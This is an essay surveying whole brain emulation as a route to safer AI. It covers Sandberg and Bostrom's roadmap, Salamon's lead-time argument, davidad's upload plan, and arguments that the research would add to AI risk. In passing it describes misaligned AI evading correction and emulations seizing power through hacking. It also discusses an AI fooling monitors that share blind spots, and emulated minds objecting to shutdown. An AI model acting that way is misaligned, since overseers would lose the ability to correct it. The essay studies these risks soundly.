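# Whole brain emulation and AI safety: what has been argued, measured and left untested

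## What whole brain emulation is and how it became linked to AI risk

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular person's brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the technical roadmap from which most later work starts. It describes scanning the structure of one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on a computer, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human or, to the standard the definition requires, for any animal. The процедure is also called "uploading" or "mind uploading". The running program is called an "emulation", though some authors write "upload", "digital person" or, following the economist Robin Hanson, "em".

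The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator that lets a laptop run programs for a 1980s home computer reproduces what the old processor and memory did, whereas an imitation would only draw similar pictures on the screen. Sandberg and Bostrom formalise the difference using a system with a state x, a rule f that turns the current state and inputs I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g that turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. The strict version is a problem because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and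 Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the person might well have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model will pick up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it has none. The diary contains too little information to determine what the writer's brain is like. This matters for AI safety because a program that talks like a trustworthy person gives little assurance about what it will do in situations its training data didn't cover.

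### Emulation, brain-like AI and AI built from scratch

Emulation is one of several possible routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do just about everything a capable human mind can do. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) sorts these routes by how much they draw on the brain.

AI built from scratch, called "de novo AI" in older texts, does not copy a brain. Today's language models are in this category even though they learn from human writing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay that accompanied the 2025 report, compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping muscles. Brain-like AI, called "neuromorphic AI" in older texts, uses the brain's algorithms without copying any person. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, the philosopher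 Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, described how programmers might learn enough of the brain's basic principles to build such a system without reproducing most of the biology. An emulation reproduces the biology of one individual's brain, in whatever detail turns out to matter, and so preserves that individual's memories and character.

Whole brain emulation has no sharp boundaries. Eth places a model of a generic human brain somewhere between brain-like AI and emulation. Partial brain emulations reproduce some of what makes brains capable but not a whole person, and the term also covers the knowledge needed to build them. They cause much of the difficulty in the safety debate, because a working model of how the cortex learns might be very useful to an AI company but would not reproduce anyone's conscience.

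### Scanning, functionalization and plasticity

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by roughly 170 trillion synapses, the contact points at which one neuron influences another. Synapse counts vary, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 trillion. Emulating a brain involves two largely separate tasks. Scanning records the structure of the particular brain. Functionalization works out the rules by which neurons compute and change, so that the scan can run as a program. Without a scan, those rules would describe only neurons in general.

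In the standard scanning method, technicians fix a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every section under an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct the tracing. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until synapses are visible under a light microscope, and it can also label particular molecules. Both methods destroy the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole.

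A connectome leaves much of a neuron's behaviour unspecified. Electron microscopes show shapes but few molecules, and the molecules (receptors, ion channels, transmitters) largely determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a cell fires. So researchers also have to record from living neurons, stimulate some and watch the others, and fit their models to the results. Biologists have had the wiring diagram for all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but still lack a faithful emulation. Running a human-sized model would also take a very large computer, but Schons regards the missing data as the main obstacle. The rules linking a neuron's structure to its behaviour are probably much the same from person to person, in which case most of the work of functionalization would need doing only once, though every new person would need a new scan.

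The least understood rules concern plasticity, the lasting change in synapses and neurons on which learning and memory depend. Biophysicists can describe fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over a few milliseconds. They know less about how synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and even less about how connections grow and disappear over days and weeks.

Most brain models so far leave out plasticity. An emulation that did the same would keep every synapse at the strength it had on the day of the scan. Activity would still run through the network, since the path of a signal over the next moment depends mostly on the wiring and the current state of the cells. The model might behave plausibly for some seconds, perhaps minutes, but it could not form lasting memories. If it heard a name, it would forget it once the activity died away, because keeping the name would require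 some synapse to change. For the same reason, it could not learn a job or permanently change its mind. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on a scale that runs from completely static networks at the bottom to networks that grow and prune their own connections at the top. They grade learning separately, from none at all, through seconds and days, to years.

If an emulation's rules for plasticity, the way synapses change, were slightly wrong, it might start out as the right person and gradually become different. Antidepressants, sedatives and lost sleep all act on the chemistry behind learning and mood, and they can change how people think and feel while leaving them recognisably themselves. The right rules are also hard to measure, because the methods precise enough to map every synapse destroy the tissue, so nobody can map the same brain twice to see what changed.

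### The 2007 workshop and the 2008 roadmap

These problems got their first systematic treatment at a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the university, invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing to work out what would have to happen before emulation became feasible. The notice for the workshop, Oxford Martin School's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2007), describes emulation as a formidable engineering problem with a well-defined goal. The organisers left ethics, personal identity and social consequences off the agenda because they thought those discussions would go better once people knew more about the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom then expanded the workshop's background paper into the 2008 roadmap.

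Much of the roadmap concerns how detailed a brain model must be. One can emulate a computer by tracking its bits and ignoring its electrons, because small-scale events hardly affect its logic. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they assume that the brain has a similar cut-off somewhere between single atoms and the whole organ. They concede that emulation is infeasible if no such cut-off exists. To describe where it might lie, they adapted an ordered list of eleven levels of detail from the neuroscientist John Fiala.

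| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions as modules, and the links between them |
| 3 | Neurons or groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages across cell membranes |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
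| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes |
| 9 | Also where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Also the positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The computing power needed rises steeply down the table, but models higher up require the modeller to understand far more about what the parts are for. An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, so the poll reflects the opinion of a small group. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail among the field's unresolved problems.

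The roadmap also defines levels of success. The lowest are a parts list and a complete scan. Higher levels include a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as humans in general do, then an emulation of one individual, which keeps most of that person's memories and skills, and then an emulation able to fill a human social role, such as a job. The safety argument requires at least the individual level, because it depends on copying someone whom others have reason to trust. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a test for a much earlier stage, in which researchers would train a snail or an insect, scan it, and check whether the emulation still shows the trained response.

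In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a team could emulate a brain without understanding how the whole system produces intelligence, provided it knew the parts and their local rules. They added that some understanding of function would be necessary in practice. How much would be necessary matters a great deal to anyone who fears that this understanding will be used to develop AI. They also listed brain-inspired engineering from partial results, with uses in pattern recognition and AI, as a benefit of emulation research. Others later saw this as the main danger. Sandberg and Bostrom did not include making AI safer among their stated reasons for interest in emulation.

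### How AI risk came in

People who worry about advanced AI reason roughly as follows. Companies are building systems that act on their own and can do more and more kinds of work. Developers set a system's goals through instructions or training, but it is hard to do this exactly. The system may follow a request literally and miss its purpose, or learn a goal in training that nobody intended. People can notice and correct such errors while the system is weak, but one that is better than people at planning and engineering might evade correction. A modest error in its goals could then do enormous harm, up to humanity losing control of its own future. Other dangers include deliberate misuse and competition that tempts companies to release unsafe systems. AI safety is the research field that tries to prevent these harms, and "alignment" is its word for making a system's goals match what people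 want.

Emulation seems to avoid the hardest part of making AI safe. Nobody would have to write down human values or train a non-human system to have them, because the copied brain would already contain them. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, describes the hoped-for result as software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". A follow-up in Berkeley in May 2024 drew 60 experts, according to Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already found reasons to doubt each of the supposed safety advantages of emulations, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter. The dispute since then has centred on three questions.

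Whether an emulation would be trustworthy depends on the fidelity of the copy, the character of the person, and what happens to someone who wakes up as software that others can copy, speed up or edit. Bostrom expected crude emulations to come before good ones and to yield distorted minds. Mineault and colleagues reply to such doubts that emulations need only be safer than the alternative routes to AGI. Even if emulations were trustworthy, a world with them would presumably go on to build superhuman AI of another kind. This second transition carries its own risk, and emulations might make it safer or more hurried.

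Supporters and opponents of research towards emulation disagree about whether it helps or harms AI safety. Supporters consider emulation a protective technology and appeal to differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Opponents worry about spillover, the use of findings from emulation research to build more capable AI. They think AI developers will learn techniques the brain uses long before the research produces an emulated person. Foresight Institute reported no consensus on whether this would happen.

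The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, and the Foresight Institute noted in 2023 that many people had come to expect AGI sooner. The plan therefore works only if AGI takes long enough to arrive and if money and effort can speed up emulation considerably. Spillover can happen before an emulation is finished, so the research could do harm even if it comes too late to help.

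### The kinds of evidence on offer

The literature on whole brain emulation and AI safety is small and rather informal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and their report leaves out ethical and social questions. The EA Forum, where much of the safety debate takes place, lists only seven items of further reading on its page about emulation. Mineault and colleagues remark that many proposals for using neuroscience in AI safety exist only as white papers, blog posts and short talks. Schons came to the subject hoping to reduce risks from advanced AI, but is now less sure that emulation would do so.

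Most of the evidence people offer is theoretical argument, which can show what would follow if an emulation had certain properties but not that it would have them. Polls and expert elicitation (collecting judgements or probabilities from invited experts by a set procedure) record what informed people believe. Experts are few, and many work on emulation because they hope for it, so these results need careful handling. Numerical estimates of dates, costs and benefits make assumptions explicit so that readers can change them, but the estimates are only as reliable as their weakest input. Laboratory experiments can test parts of the case, such as whether a model with an animal's wiring reproduces the animal's behaviour, or whether training an AI on brain recordings makes it more robust. No experiment can yet test the character of an emulated person. The historical record bears mainly on spillover,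 since we can examine how much AI has gained from brain research so far, but past neuroscience never had a complete map of a mammal's brain.

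## Arguments that emulated people would make advanced AI safer

Anna Salamon made the fullest early case for emulation as a route to safe AI in a talk at AGI-11, the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. She wrote it with Carl Shulman, her colleague at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) later released the video, slides and transcript.

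Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, assumes that AGI would change the world very quickly, because anyone with enough hardware could copy it, run it faster or have it improve itself. She also assumes that most goals a powerful AI might have would lead it to rearrange the world in ways that kill people. Emulations don't remove this danger, since emulated researchers could design AGI too, and sooner than biological ones. So she treats a world with emulations as a stage on the way to one of four lasting outcomes: extinction, totalitarianism, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) that nobody controls, or an intelligence explosion that somebody does control. In her view, emulation helps if it makes the controlled explosion more likely, and she thinks it probably does.

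Emulations only need to leave humanity better placed for the second transition, the later step to superhuman AI, than it would be without them. This is a fairly modest requirement, since they could meet it without being very safe or staying safe forever.

### People as a known quantity

Most of emulation's appeal is that an emulated person would care from the start about other people and about staying alive. Salamon made this point more cautiously than some later writers. She told her audience that emulations would care about "your arrangement of atoms, maybe", and showed a picture of marching soldiers, who also have human values. An emulation with human motives probably wouldn't take people apart to use their atoms, but it might still be ambitious, cruel or loyal to the wrong side.

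Since emulations would be people, society could also prepare for them before they existed. In the conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) suggests using what psychologists already know to choose whom to scan. She also suggests building institutions for emulations using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do what the rule-maker wants. For example, a laboratory might look for candidates who had stayed honest under pressure, and decide in advance who could copy their emulations and who could switch them off. In 2011 nobody could prepare this way for AI built from scratch, because nobody knew what it would be like. Emulation's advantage has shrunk since then, because AI companies now have systems they can study every day, while nobody has an emulation.

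Because emulated people would be software, they could be tested in ways that no employer could test staff. Salamon imagined saving a person in a known state, running them through the same situation repeatedly, and then giving them a narrow role in which their behaviour was predictable. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, and conceded that moral objections might rule it out. She also noted that a dictator could use the same method to keep people's goals as he wanted them. Even in a well-meaning laboratory, a restarted person would lose everything they had learned after the save, so they couldn't work through a problem that takes years unless somebody wrote the results down for them.

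### Monitoring, and more thinking per unit of computing

The abstract contains two further arguments, which depend on speed and copying. According to Salamon, many copies of fast emulations could monitor later AI systems that are less like humans. If an AI produces a hundred times as much text as one person can read, a human overseer can read only one per cent of it, but an emulation running a hundred times faster could read it all. Other supporters have since added that developers could consult emulations cheaply at every step of an AI project, whereas consulting biological experts is slow and expensive.

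All of this requires an emulation to need little computing power relative to the AI it is watching, which is doubtful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) includes an estimate that the chips needed for one emulation could instead run well over a thousand copies of a leading language model. One emulation can't supervise a thousand copies that each write as fast as it reads. Copies of one person would also share that person's blind spots, so an AI that learned to fool one of them could fool them all. Scanning several very different people would help, but it would cost several times as much.

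Salamon expected the speed of emulations to favour theoretical understanding over brute force, because faster researchers have less computation available for each year of thought. Suppose the world's computers perform C operations in a calendar year. A biological researcher gets one year of thought for those C operations. An emulation that runs s times faster gets s years of thought, which leaves C/s operations for each. At a thousandfold speed-up, a computation that takes one day feels to the emulation as though it takes nearly three years, so it has good reason to work out on paper whether a design is sound before running it. An AI whose designers understand it is presumably easier to make safe.

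In the talk she connected this with a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. As computers get faster, building something dangerous takes less intelligence. But emulations would speed up along with the computers. If s grows in proportion to C, then C/s stays the same, and from the emulations' point of view computers stop improving. This holds only for the emulations, because biological programmers would get the faster computers without any extra time to think.

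Salamon also offered some social reasons. Copies of one person might find it easier to agree with each other. Emulations might live indefinitely and so take more care of the future, and having already lived through one technological upheaval, they might take warnings about the next more seriously. These are guesses, and one can just as easily guess the opposite, for example that someone with a backup may take more risks. Salamon also worried that the ease of cooperation among copies might let groups of identical emulations seize power by economic means or by hacking.

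### How four years become four thousand

The example people remember from the talk concerns the atomic bomb. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country, by Salamon's reckoning. In a race, a lead gives the front runner time to be careful, because it can afford to spend that time on safety without being overtaken. Emulations would stretch the time:

subjective lead = calendar lead × speed-up

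A four-year lead would give a project 400 years of research time at a hundredfold speed-up, or 4,000 years at a thousandfold. Salamon claims that the leading project could use that time to design better safety measures before anyone else caught up.

The multiplication is fine, but a good deal has to be true before the answer means anything.

The plan works only if nobody else has emulations or reaches AGI by another route during the four years. A rival with equally fast emulations could do twenty years' worth of thinking in about a week, so the leader must finish its work before a rival has them. The leader also has to prevent theft. A country that stole plans for the atomic bomb still had to build factories, but an emulation is a very large file that a thief with the hardware could run.

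The argument requires enough hardware to run many emulations, and hardware fast enough to run each one faster than real time. A thousand copies at normal speed produce a thousand years of work every year, but they can't do a thousand years of work in sequence, with each result building on the last. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a top speed of about five times real time, which would let an emulated person do twenty years of sequential work in four. The argument still works at that speed, but the benefit is less dramatic.

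The argument also assumes that the project is limited by thinking time, since emulation speeds up only thought. If testing a safety method means training a large AI for a month, the project can fit 48 such tests in a row into its four years, even if its researchers experience four thousand. Salamon would presumably answer that people with that much time would find methods that need less testing. They might, but nobody knows whether thought alone can solve the problem of making AI safe.

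The emulated researchers would also have to stay sane and cooperative and keep learning. No human has lived to 130, and no one knows what a mind would be like after a thousand years. Restarting people from saved copies would avoid old age, but each restarted copy would have to catch up on everything its predecessors had done, which could be centuries of work. Over time the group would develop its own customs and probably its own politics, and its members might not want to work on what the laboratory had planned four calendar years earlier.

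How fast emulations run seems to matter less than whether the leader stays ahead and its emulated staff stay trustworthy. A modest lead would be worth having if the staff were reliable, but even a lead of 4,000 years could be a disaster if they weren't. Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation arrive first, partly because the same research speeds up brain-like AI. She concluded only that accelerating emulation was worth investigating.

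### Safety in numbers, and less demand for AI

Looser versions of the argument were already circulating online in 2010. In one, society uploads a thousand engineers, psychologists, philosophers and others, and if a few turn out to be sociopaths, the rest restrain them. Ordinary voters also understand the danger of a powerful sociopath more easily than the danger of a badly specified goal. Critics replied that power also corrupts people who aren't sociopaths, and that uploading them doesn't prevent this. They also asked whether the money would do more good in AI safety research, since theory might need a longer head start than institutions.

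Some supporters also thought emulation was close to all-or-nothing. They expected a design that worked at all to have roughly the right motives, which would leave developers little to gain from cutting corners. Shulman evidently came to doubt this, and in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012) he warned that the first useful emulations might be unstable or inhuman, and that a developer who waited for better ones could lose its lead.

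More recent supporters have added economic and security arguments. If emulated people could do much of the work for which companies want AI, building AI would be less profitable and its development might slow down. A society with emulations would also get used to policing large computers, because an emulated criminal could hide in one and a kidnapper could hold an emulation there. Defenders would already have fast digital minds of their own when powerful AI arrived.

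The argument about policing is better, since it doesn't require anyone to give up a profitable technology. The argument about demand looks weak because emulated workers would need rest and expect rights, so employers would still have reasons to prefer AI. A faster-growing economy would also have more money to spend on developing AI. If emulations cost far more to run than either people or AI, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* states, they would barely reduce the demand for AI.

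### davidad's proposal to speed up the researchers

In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, better known as davidad, presented a more concrete plan at the Foresight Institute's workshop, which was to upload alignment researchers and run them faster. Most other proposals for a safer future involve slowing AI down or making these researchers more productive. davidad described his plan as the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The host of *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue with davidad, Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, compared it to OpenAI's plan at the time to build an automated alignment researcher. Unlike a language model, an upload starts out as a person, which might give a better guarantee of its motives.

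The plan depends on davidad's argument that a scan could ignore most of what is inside a cell if it recorded the density of each of several dozen kinds of protein in the cell membranes. He reasoned that people react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. Chemicals diffuse too slowly to carry signals in that time, except across the tiny gap at a synapse, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical, and that happens at the membranes. Technicians would use expansion microscopy, swelling the tissue elevenfold in every direction and tagging the proteins with fluorescent labels.

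A brain and spinal cord of 1,400 cubic centimetres, swollen to that extent, would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covers about a hundred-trillionth of a cubic metre per second, so finishing the scan in ten years would take roughly 600,000 microscopes and cost about $120 billion. To find out how the scan should behave once it is running, davidad suggested practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish. A team could record an organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording.

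His main worry was the labelling. He was about 70% confident that the membrane proteins would be a blocker, and about 30% confident that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be. Readers of the dialogue raised a more basic objection, that the argument from reaction times identifies the parts of the brain that matter for quick reactions, whereas alignment research takes months of learning, and a copy without plasticity can't learn. One commenter granted that an emulated string theorist without plasticity would still beat GPT-4 at string theory, but doubted it could write groundbreaking papers as the living one does.

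The host replied by imagining that a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad is scanned while walking into the exam, and that the copy is run with its synapses fixed. He guessed that the copy would do about as well as the living student, partly because he half remembered one medallist telling him that answers would suddenly appear. The critic answered that the real learning had happened over months of practice before the exam. That seems right, and it limits what fixed copies could do for AI safety, because nobody has yet done the equivalent of that practice in AI safety.

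davidad largely agreed. He said he had often pointed out that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. They could still be useful if people can split hard problems into small pieces and solve each piece separately, an idea known as factored cognition, but he was very unsure that they can. He added that even with working plasticity he didn't think the plan would save the world, which was part of the reason he had stopped pursuing it.

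Others in the same discussion asked what fast researchers would achieve. One participant thought a community of ordinary alignment researchers with a hundred years to work could probably solve the problem, if it has a solution. Another expected them to spend the hundred years, choose a plausible solution that didn't work, and kill everyone. Neither offered much evidence, and it's hard to think what the evidence would be. The disagreement also matters for the lead-time example, because extra centuries help only if the researchers can tell whether a plausible solution actually works.

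### Restatements since 2024

Others have continued to make the case since davidad lost interest in it. In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares thought humanity shouldn't try to align superhuman AI at its present level of intelligence. They wanted to leave alignment to people who had first become smarter, for example through uploading. Carlsmith, who quotes the update in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), understands MIRI's favoured strategy as a global pause on advanced AI followed by this kind of enhancement. Copying a brain could take a long time, so without the pause the enhanced people would probably come too late.

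Carlsmith thinks a civilisation's chances of handling AI well depend on how well it can build AI safely, measure the risks and hold back when necessary, all of which take skilled work. Emulations could do this work, running fast and being copied like software but having human motives "by default", so he counts them as improved human labour rather than AI.

He attaches so many conditions to the default that it is debatable how much of it remains. He counts a copy as AI if it is too crude to preserve human motives. A good copy also has to keep its motives over time. He allows that giving an AI good motives may be easier than making a copy that has them, because developers deliberately shape an AI's motives, while nobody designed those of the person being scanned.

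### Copies with parts that were never human

The argument that an emulation would inherit the original person's values is strongest if the copy contains everything that mattered in the original. Real projects would have gaps where a mechanism is unknown. The obvious way to fill a gap is with machine learning. Researchers would put an adjustable formula in place of the unknown mechanism and tune it until the model performs well.

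According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), every gap filled by training weakens the safety case. Suppose nobody can measure how some class of synapses changes overnight. Many learning rules would let the model remember a list of words the next morning, but only a few resemble the person's own. Training finds a rule that works, but nothing in particular steers it toward the human one. The resulting emulation might pass for the original for thirty seconds and then drift over days as it learned in ways no human ever has. Training it to imitate the person more closely doesn't solve this, because it can match the behaviour in the training data without matching the process that produced it.

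Supporters of emulation had accepted much of this three years earlier. In the davidad dialogue, the host asked about the shortcut of training a huge neural network to predict brain activity, as language models predict words. Thiergart thought this would lose most of the reason for expecting human values and might produce something powerful and misaligned. davidad agreed that such a network could go wrong in situations unlike its training. He argued that a scan of the brain's physical structure would let researchers deduce how the brain behaves in new situations, whereas a trained network has to extrapolate. Sandberg distinguished human copies from "humanish" ones, which look and act human but work differently inside. He expected a copy constrained by real brain structure to be human rather than humanish, since the simplest system that reproduces many features of a mind may be an actual mind.

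The objection to learned parts is fairly mild when they are trained on biological measurements, but serious when they are trained on the emulation's overall performance. Neuroscientists have found in mouse cortex that a synapse's size predicts its strength, and a model that learns this relationship can be checked against further recordings. If a team instead tunes a learning rule until the whole emulation performs well, they know only that it performs well. Unfortunately, the slow changes behind learning and character are the hardest to record, so teams would be most tempted to train on performance there.

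Defenders have several replies, most of them in the comments on the same post. One is that a sensible project would emulate flies, then mice, then perhaps small primates before humans, and compare each copy with the animal. People of ordinary ability could run such tests, whereas it's very hard for anyone to tell whether alignment research is making progress. This reply answers doubts about the basic machinery well, because mammals share a lot of it. It is weaker against doubts about values, because a mouse can show that it remembers a maze but can't be tested on whether it keeps promises or stays politically loyal. For humans, Sandberg proposed checking whether an emulation's responses have causes similar to those of a person's responses. He thought experience in detecting when language models only appear to understand would help in designing the tests.

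Another reply is that small errors may cancel out. If the emulation's mistakes resemble random noise in the firing of every neuron, the person might hardly notice. The 2026 post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts worse errors, with whole mechanisms missing or distorted, so that the copy doesn't form certain concepts or doesn't feel dread at things that ought to frighten it. Because mild drugs and small genetic differences can alter personality, the post concludes that uploading someone might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

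Another proposal is to stop each copy before it has time to drift. A laboratory could run a snapshot of a person for a fixed period, save its notes, and start the next snapshot from the original state. Snapshots could pass parts of a problem to one another and judge the work they got back. One commenter thought that even a copy that lasted only two weeks might beat any current AI at making decisions the original person would endorse on reflection. The post's author doubted that copies lasting two or even thirty minutes could get humanity out of danger this way. He thought it might become possible at around five or ten hours, and that a month was probably enough. But he also thought a copy that stayed human for months would be about as hard to make as one that stayed human indefinitely. If so, this approach would work best for projects that had already nearly succeeded at making a lasting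 copy.

### A good copy in a strange position

Even if the copying is perfect, a lifetime of decent behaviour in ordinary situations is limited evidence about what an emulated person will do, because nobody has ever been in their position. Their body is dead, they live in a computer belonging to somebody else, and there are other copies of them. They may think much faster than everyone they used to know, and can perhaps edit their own mind.

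Carlsmith thinks people can mostly live safely alongside one another in large part because their options are limited, and not only because of their values. Almost nobody is in a position to take over the world, and laws, police and other people stop those who try. There is no long record of humans turning down absolute power when they had a good chance of getting it. If emulations had the options that people fear an advanced AI would have, human motives alone shouldn't reassure anyone. Humans also aren't "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down. Developers can at least try to build an AI that accepts being switched off, but an emulated person may object.

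The natural response is to choose the right person to scan, an idea that goes back to Salamon's abstract. The scan destroys the brain, though, so only people who accept that can be chosen. A sceptic in the davidad discussion expected the volunteers to be unusual and some of them to be dangerous fanatics. Others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers and the terminally ill, many of whom are sane and public-spirited. Volunteers would surely come forward, but they would also need to be outstanding at alignment research and safe with enormous power, and nobody has a test for the latter.

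Uploading many people might help, as in the old proposal to upload a thousand and let them restrain one another. This would recreate some of the ordinary checks on power within the group, but it would not protect anyone outside it. One reader of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* pointed out that societies with very large differences in power have rarely treated their weaker members well, and that enhanced emulations would have a greater power advantage over other people than any aristocracy had.

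In several versions of the argument, the emulation raises its own intelligence until it can deal with dangerous AI, which adds another difficulty. Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. If a common drug can change someone's personality, making them vastly more intelligent might change it much more, and the edited person would be a poor judge of whether anything had gone wrong.

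According to the 2026 post, a true emulation would still be worth the risk. The post regards such a person as an aligned or mostly aligned AGI and says that careful safeguards could get them through self-modification. It opposes the research needed to get there. The defenders' strongest reply is that an emulation would be worth the risk, but this depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Someone who expects AI built from scratch to kill everyone should accept a fairly unreliable emulation. Mineault and colleagues argued similarly that emulation should be judged by whether it is safer than other routes.

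Someone more optimistic about ordinary AI can reasonably reject the argument that emulated people would be safer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points to how much effort companies will have put into designing, aligning and testing their AI systems, and to how much of a language model's internal state researchers can inspect. An emulation would also be software, so its owners could read the strength of every synapse, but they couldn't redesign its architecture to make the numbers easier to understand. The memo is also sceptical of a more modest proposal, that researchers study an emulation to learn about human values. They can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models have absorbed much of what humans have written about right and wrong. An emulation might add to what researchers can learn from these sources, but creating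 one would require a person to die.

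## Arguments that research towards emulation would add to AI risk

Someone who believes that an emulated person would be safe can still oppose the research needed to make one, because the research might stall partway, and whatever scientists learn before then will be available to people who want to build AI. Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence*, and much of the later debate has been about extending it or finding a way round it.

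### Getting brain-like AI by accident

Bostrom's first argument was that emulation research could spill over into AI. He treated this as a case of technology coupling, where work on one technology also advances another. An AI developer could use an emulation project's findings about neurons immediately, without scanning anyone's brain. In The Conversation in 2014, he predicted that emulation research would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind.

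Bostrom thought this would be bad because he expected brain-like AI to be less safe than AI built from scratch. In the same article he compared developers to students in an exam, where a student who works out the answers probably understands more than one who copies them from a classmate. A developer who borrows mechanisms from the brain may likewise end up with a system that works for reasons nobody understands. An emulation team would also be copying, but its copy would include the person's motives, whereas brain-like AI would have some of the brain's abilities and whatever goals its developers managed to give it. Bostrom's claim is about averages, since he accepted that some designs built from scratch would be worse than some brain-like ones.

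Bostrom then asked whether it would be safer if emulation did come first. An unmodified emulation would have familiar human strengths and weaknesses, but people would know much less about how it would respond to enhancement, and careful programmers might design an AI that stayed predictable as it improved. He was also unsure that emulations would take over the economy more slowly than AI. Their takeover might be slower if they needed so much computing power that few spare computers were available for them to expand into. But the notes in *Superintelligence 27* mention that emulation technology might arrive abruptly, which is a reason to expect the opposite. A slow transition would leave more time to correct mistakes, but Bostrom thought it would also make a world of many competing powers more likely, which he doubted was desirable.

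### Two dangerous transitions

His other objection applies even if emulation research succeeds and nothing leaks. AI doesn't have to keep the brain's design, so mature AI should be more powerful than any emulation and would make emulations obsolete for everything except preserving particular people. A world that developed AI first might therefore have only one transition to get through, whereas a world that developed emulations first would still face the transition to AI.

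Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and *s* the chance that the second transition does, given that humanity survived the first. Then

total risk with emulation first = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *s*

and emulation first is safer only if this comes to less than *a*, the risk of going straight to AI. The percentages below are invented, and show what three people with different views of AI might conclude.

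| Invented example | Straight to AI (*a*) | Arrival of emulations (*e*) | Second transition (*s*) | Total with emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about AI | 5% | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| Middling view | 30% | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Pessimist about AI | 80% | 10% | 60% | 64% |

The optimist should want AI first, however well emulations would handle the second transition, because on that view the arrival of emulations is by itself riskier than going straight to AI. The pessimist should want emulation first. On the middling view, the answer depends on whether *s* is above or below about 22%, and nobody can estimate *s* that precisely.

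Bostrom did expect *s* to be lower than *a*. Emulations would be fast and numerous, so a new AI would be less far ahead of its overseers. The leading project might also gain time, as in Salamon's atomic bomb argument. In Bostrom's version, the project has a six-month lead and its emulations run 100,000 times faster than people, which gives them fifty thousand subjective years to work on AI safety. This requires Salamon's assumptions and a much faster computer. Bostrom concluded that emulations would probably make the later arrival of AI safer, but that it was very unclear whether this would make up for the risk of the emulations themselves.

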